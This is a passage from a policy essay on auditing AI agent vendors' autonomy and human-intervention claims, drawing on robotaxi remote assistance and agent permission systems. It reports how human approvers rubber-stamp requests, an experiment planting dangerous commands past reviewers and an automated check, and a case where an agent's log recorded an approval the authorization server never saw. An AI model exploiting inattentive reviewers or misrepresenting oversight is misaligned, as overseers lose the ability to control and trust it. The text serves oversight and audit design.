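Only a few developers have published an intervention rate and defined what counts as an intervention. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the AIOS agent system from the banking software company Zafin, counts an intervention whenever a human must "steer, correct, or guide" the work. It reports an average of 2.9 interventions per request and a median of 2, and states that a single intervention means the workflow is not yet fully autonomous.

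That is more candid than most marketing. We can tell from the median that at least half of the requests needed two or more interventions, so at most half could have been fully autonomous. The case study would have been more useful if it had also given the share of requests that needed none. It is also unclear whether approving the work without changes counted as an intervention.

The fictional vendor could publish this: "In March 2026, 25 percent of invoices (margin of error 4 points) reached the customer's accounts without involvement by our staff, our contractors or the customer's staff. In a separate test without people, the agent completed 60 percent of invoices correctly and made errors in 10 percent."

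A published rate should also come with a list of changes that would void it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a list for every claim about a bank's agent. Its examples include a new area of use, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, and a new model that may behave differently. For autonomy claims, the list should also include a change in who approves the agent's actions, and perhaps any large change in the number of contractors.

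### Where cars are a poor model

Most of the precedents for these steps come from self-driving cars, but agents differ from them in ways that affect the audit. A mile is the same length for every robotaxi company, even if some miles are harder than others, but an agent's tasks have no standard size. If a human steps in once in every 20 invoices, then 95 percent of invoices involve no human. If the vendor counts reading, matching, entering and filing as four separate tasks, the figure rises to 98.75 percent even though the work is the same.

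An agent with a web browser and a password can reach anything the password gives access to, so its limits can't be drawn on a map like a robotaxi's service area. The closest equivalent is a list of the tools and accounts the agent may use and the actions it may take. Hsu and colleagues identify 52 possible uses for agents in finance alone and sort agents' actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents.

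An agent's customer often supervises it, unlike a robotaxi's passenger, so much of the human labour may happen in the customer's office, where the vendor has no records of it. Customers may also not understand this role. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to substantial decisions.

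Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

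An audit that counts every approval as human involvement would make such an agent look closely supervised. Hsu and colleagues would classify it by what the reviewers do. If the records show people approving everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. They suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they would also test reviewers with planted errors, which the system blocks before they take effect.

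The reviewer may be another AI system. Anthropic's automated check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the gap between the check and the testers is large.

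A vendor can truthfully count a task as having no human involvement if only an AI checked it. The vendor should still disclose that an AI did the check, because a customer who reads that the work is "reviewed" will probably assume a person reviewed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that developers never use "verified" without naming who or what did the checking and how separate the checker was from the agent.

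The new default also shows how quickly a rate can go out of date. The number of human approvals per session presumably fell sharply once the automated check took over, even where the underlying model stayed the same. Some agents change every week, which is too often for a full audit each time, so a vendor could trace a small random sample every month and commission a full audit after a major change.

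### Outside checks so far

The car industry has more experience with structured safety arguments, or safety cases, than with checking human intervention rates. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover but not how well the product must perform. According to Covington, commenters objected that California's draft safety-case rule went beyond industry definitions such as UL 4600's, and the DMV rejected the objection.

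Either kind of safety case can support a car that needs frequent remote help, as long as it accounts for that help. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), French guidance from DGITM, states that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the intervention must be part of its safety demonstration. The same principle would suit agents. If a vendor's safety argument depends on contractors catching errors, the contractors should be tested as part of the system.

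In November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had independently audited its remote assistance programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors reviewed training and working practices and watched the operation for several days. They found that Waymo followed the industry guidance in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), which describes when a car may ask for help.

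The audit is good evidence that the programme exists roughly as Waymo describes it, and that someone outside the company has seen it at work. But Waymo's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so it supports the claim about human roles but not any claim about how often requests occur. Within about two months of the announcement, the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's assistants, and one of them wrongly told a car that a school bus wasn't loading. Neither failure proves that TÜV SÜD was wrong, because staff can follow good procedures and still be too few or make mistakes.

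In August 2026 the same industry consortium added training guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). It also aims to standardise how companies communicate about these programmes. If it leads companies to define their terms the same way, later audits will be easier to compare.

There are many proposals for auditing AI agents but little auditing in practice. South and colleagues argued in 2025 that other parties should be able to verify who authorised an agent to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, actions and results, and for the companies that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording whether someone approved each action, which is the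 information an autonomy audit needs most.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could comply fully and still have no record of its contractors' work.

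Hsu and colleagues' draft, published through the industry group MLCommons, would show readers how much checking a claim has had. At Level 1, a bank compiles its own documents and a named person signs the result. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. An ordinary advertisement wouldn't reach Level 1. The draft involves an outside body only at Level 3, whereas autonomy certificates would come from one from the start.

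### Cost, confidentiality and independence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even a basic outside audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the most thorough kinds would cost several million dollars a year. Checking one autonomy claim should cost far less, because those audits would cover a company's safety and security much more broadly. If each task takes 15 minutes to trace, a sample of 400 tasks takes 100 hours, although matching records from several companies could easily add weeks.

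The two lowest levels of audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme could miss a vendor that hides its use of a contracting firm. Auditors at the lowest level take most of a company's statements at face value, and those at the next level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Payroll and supplier payments are a useful extra check because a company can leave workers out of a log more easily than it can avoid paying them.

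Confidentiality is an obstacle because the logs may contain customers' invoices and the vendor's trade secrets. Auditors can work on the vendor's premises, see only the fields they need, and publish only the rate, its definition and the margin of error. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. If a vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable to the vendor.

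The auditor's independence is harder to secure because the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that the fee must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor may hope for repeat business. They want limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and vendors, and research into other ways to pay for audits. Large customers could also commission audits of autonomy claims, since they have a direct interest in the answer and already hold some of the records.

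### The risk of rewarding less oversight

If buyers and investors reward low intervention rates, companies have a reason to discourage useful interventions. A vendor could quickly lower its rate by telling contractors to stop checking doubtful invoices, or by making the agent guess instead of asking. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had the same incentive when the public ranked them by miles per disengagement.

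Staufer and colleagues caution that "more autonomy is not necessarily better", and *HAS-Bench* warns that a higher human intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean better performance. An auditor can reduce the temptation to cut human checks just to make an agent look more autonomous by reporting interventions by type. Rescues after the agent fails are evidence that it depends on people, but random quality checks aren't, and a vendor shouldn't look worse for doing more of them. Publishing the error rate beside the intervention rate would also expose a vendor that improved one by letting the other get worse.

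Companies sometimes have the opposite incentive. A bank may want to assure its regulator that a person approves every payment, while the firm that sold it the agent advertises that the agent works alone. Zhao's email case concerns a claim similar to the bank's, "a person approves every external email". In one instance, the agent's log contained a click on a confirmation button, but the company's authorization server had no record that anyone had approved that recipient and attachment. Tracing tasks can therefore expose human oversight that a company claims but doesn't carry out, as well as human work that it has hidden.

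Under Hsu and colleagues' rule about reflexive approvals, a bank that wants its agent in the less autonomous tier has to keep its reviewers attentive. But a start-up that wants to advertise greater autonomy could move up a tier by letting its reviewers approve without reading.
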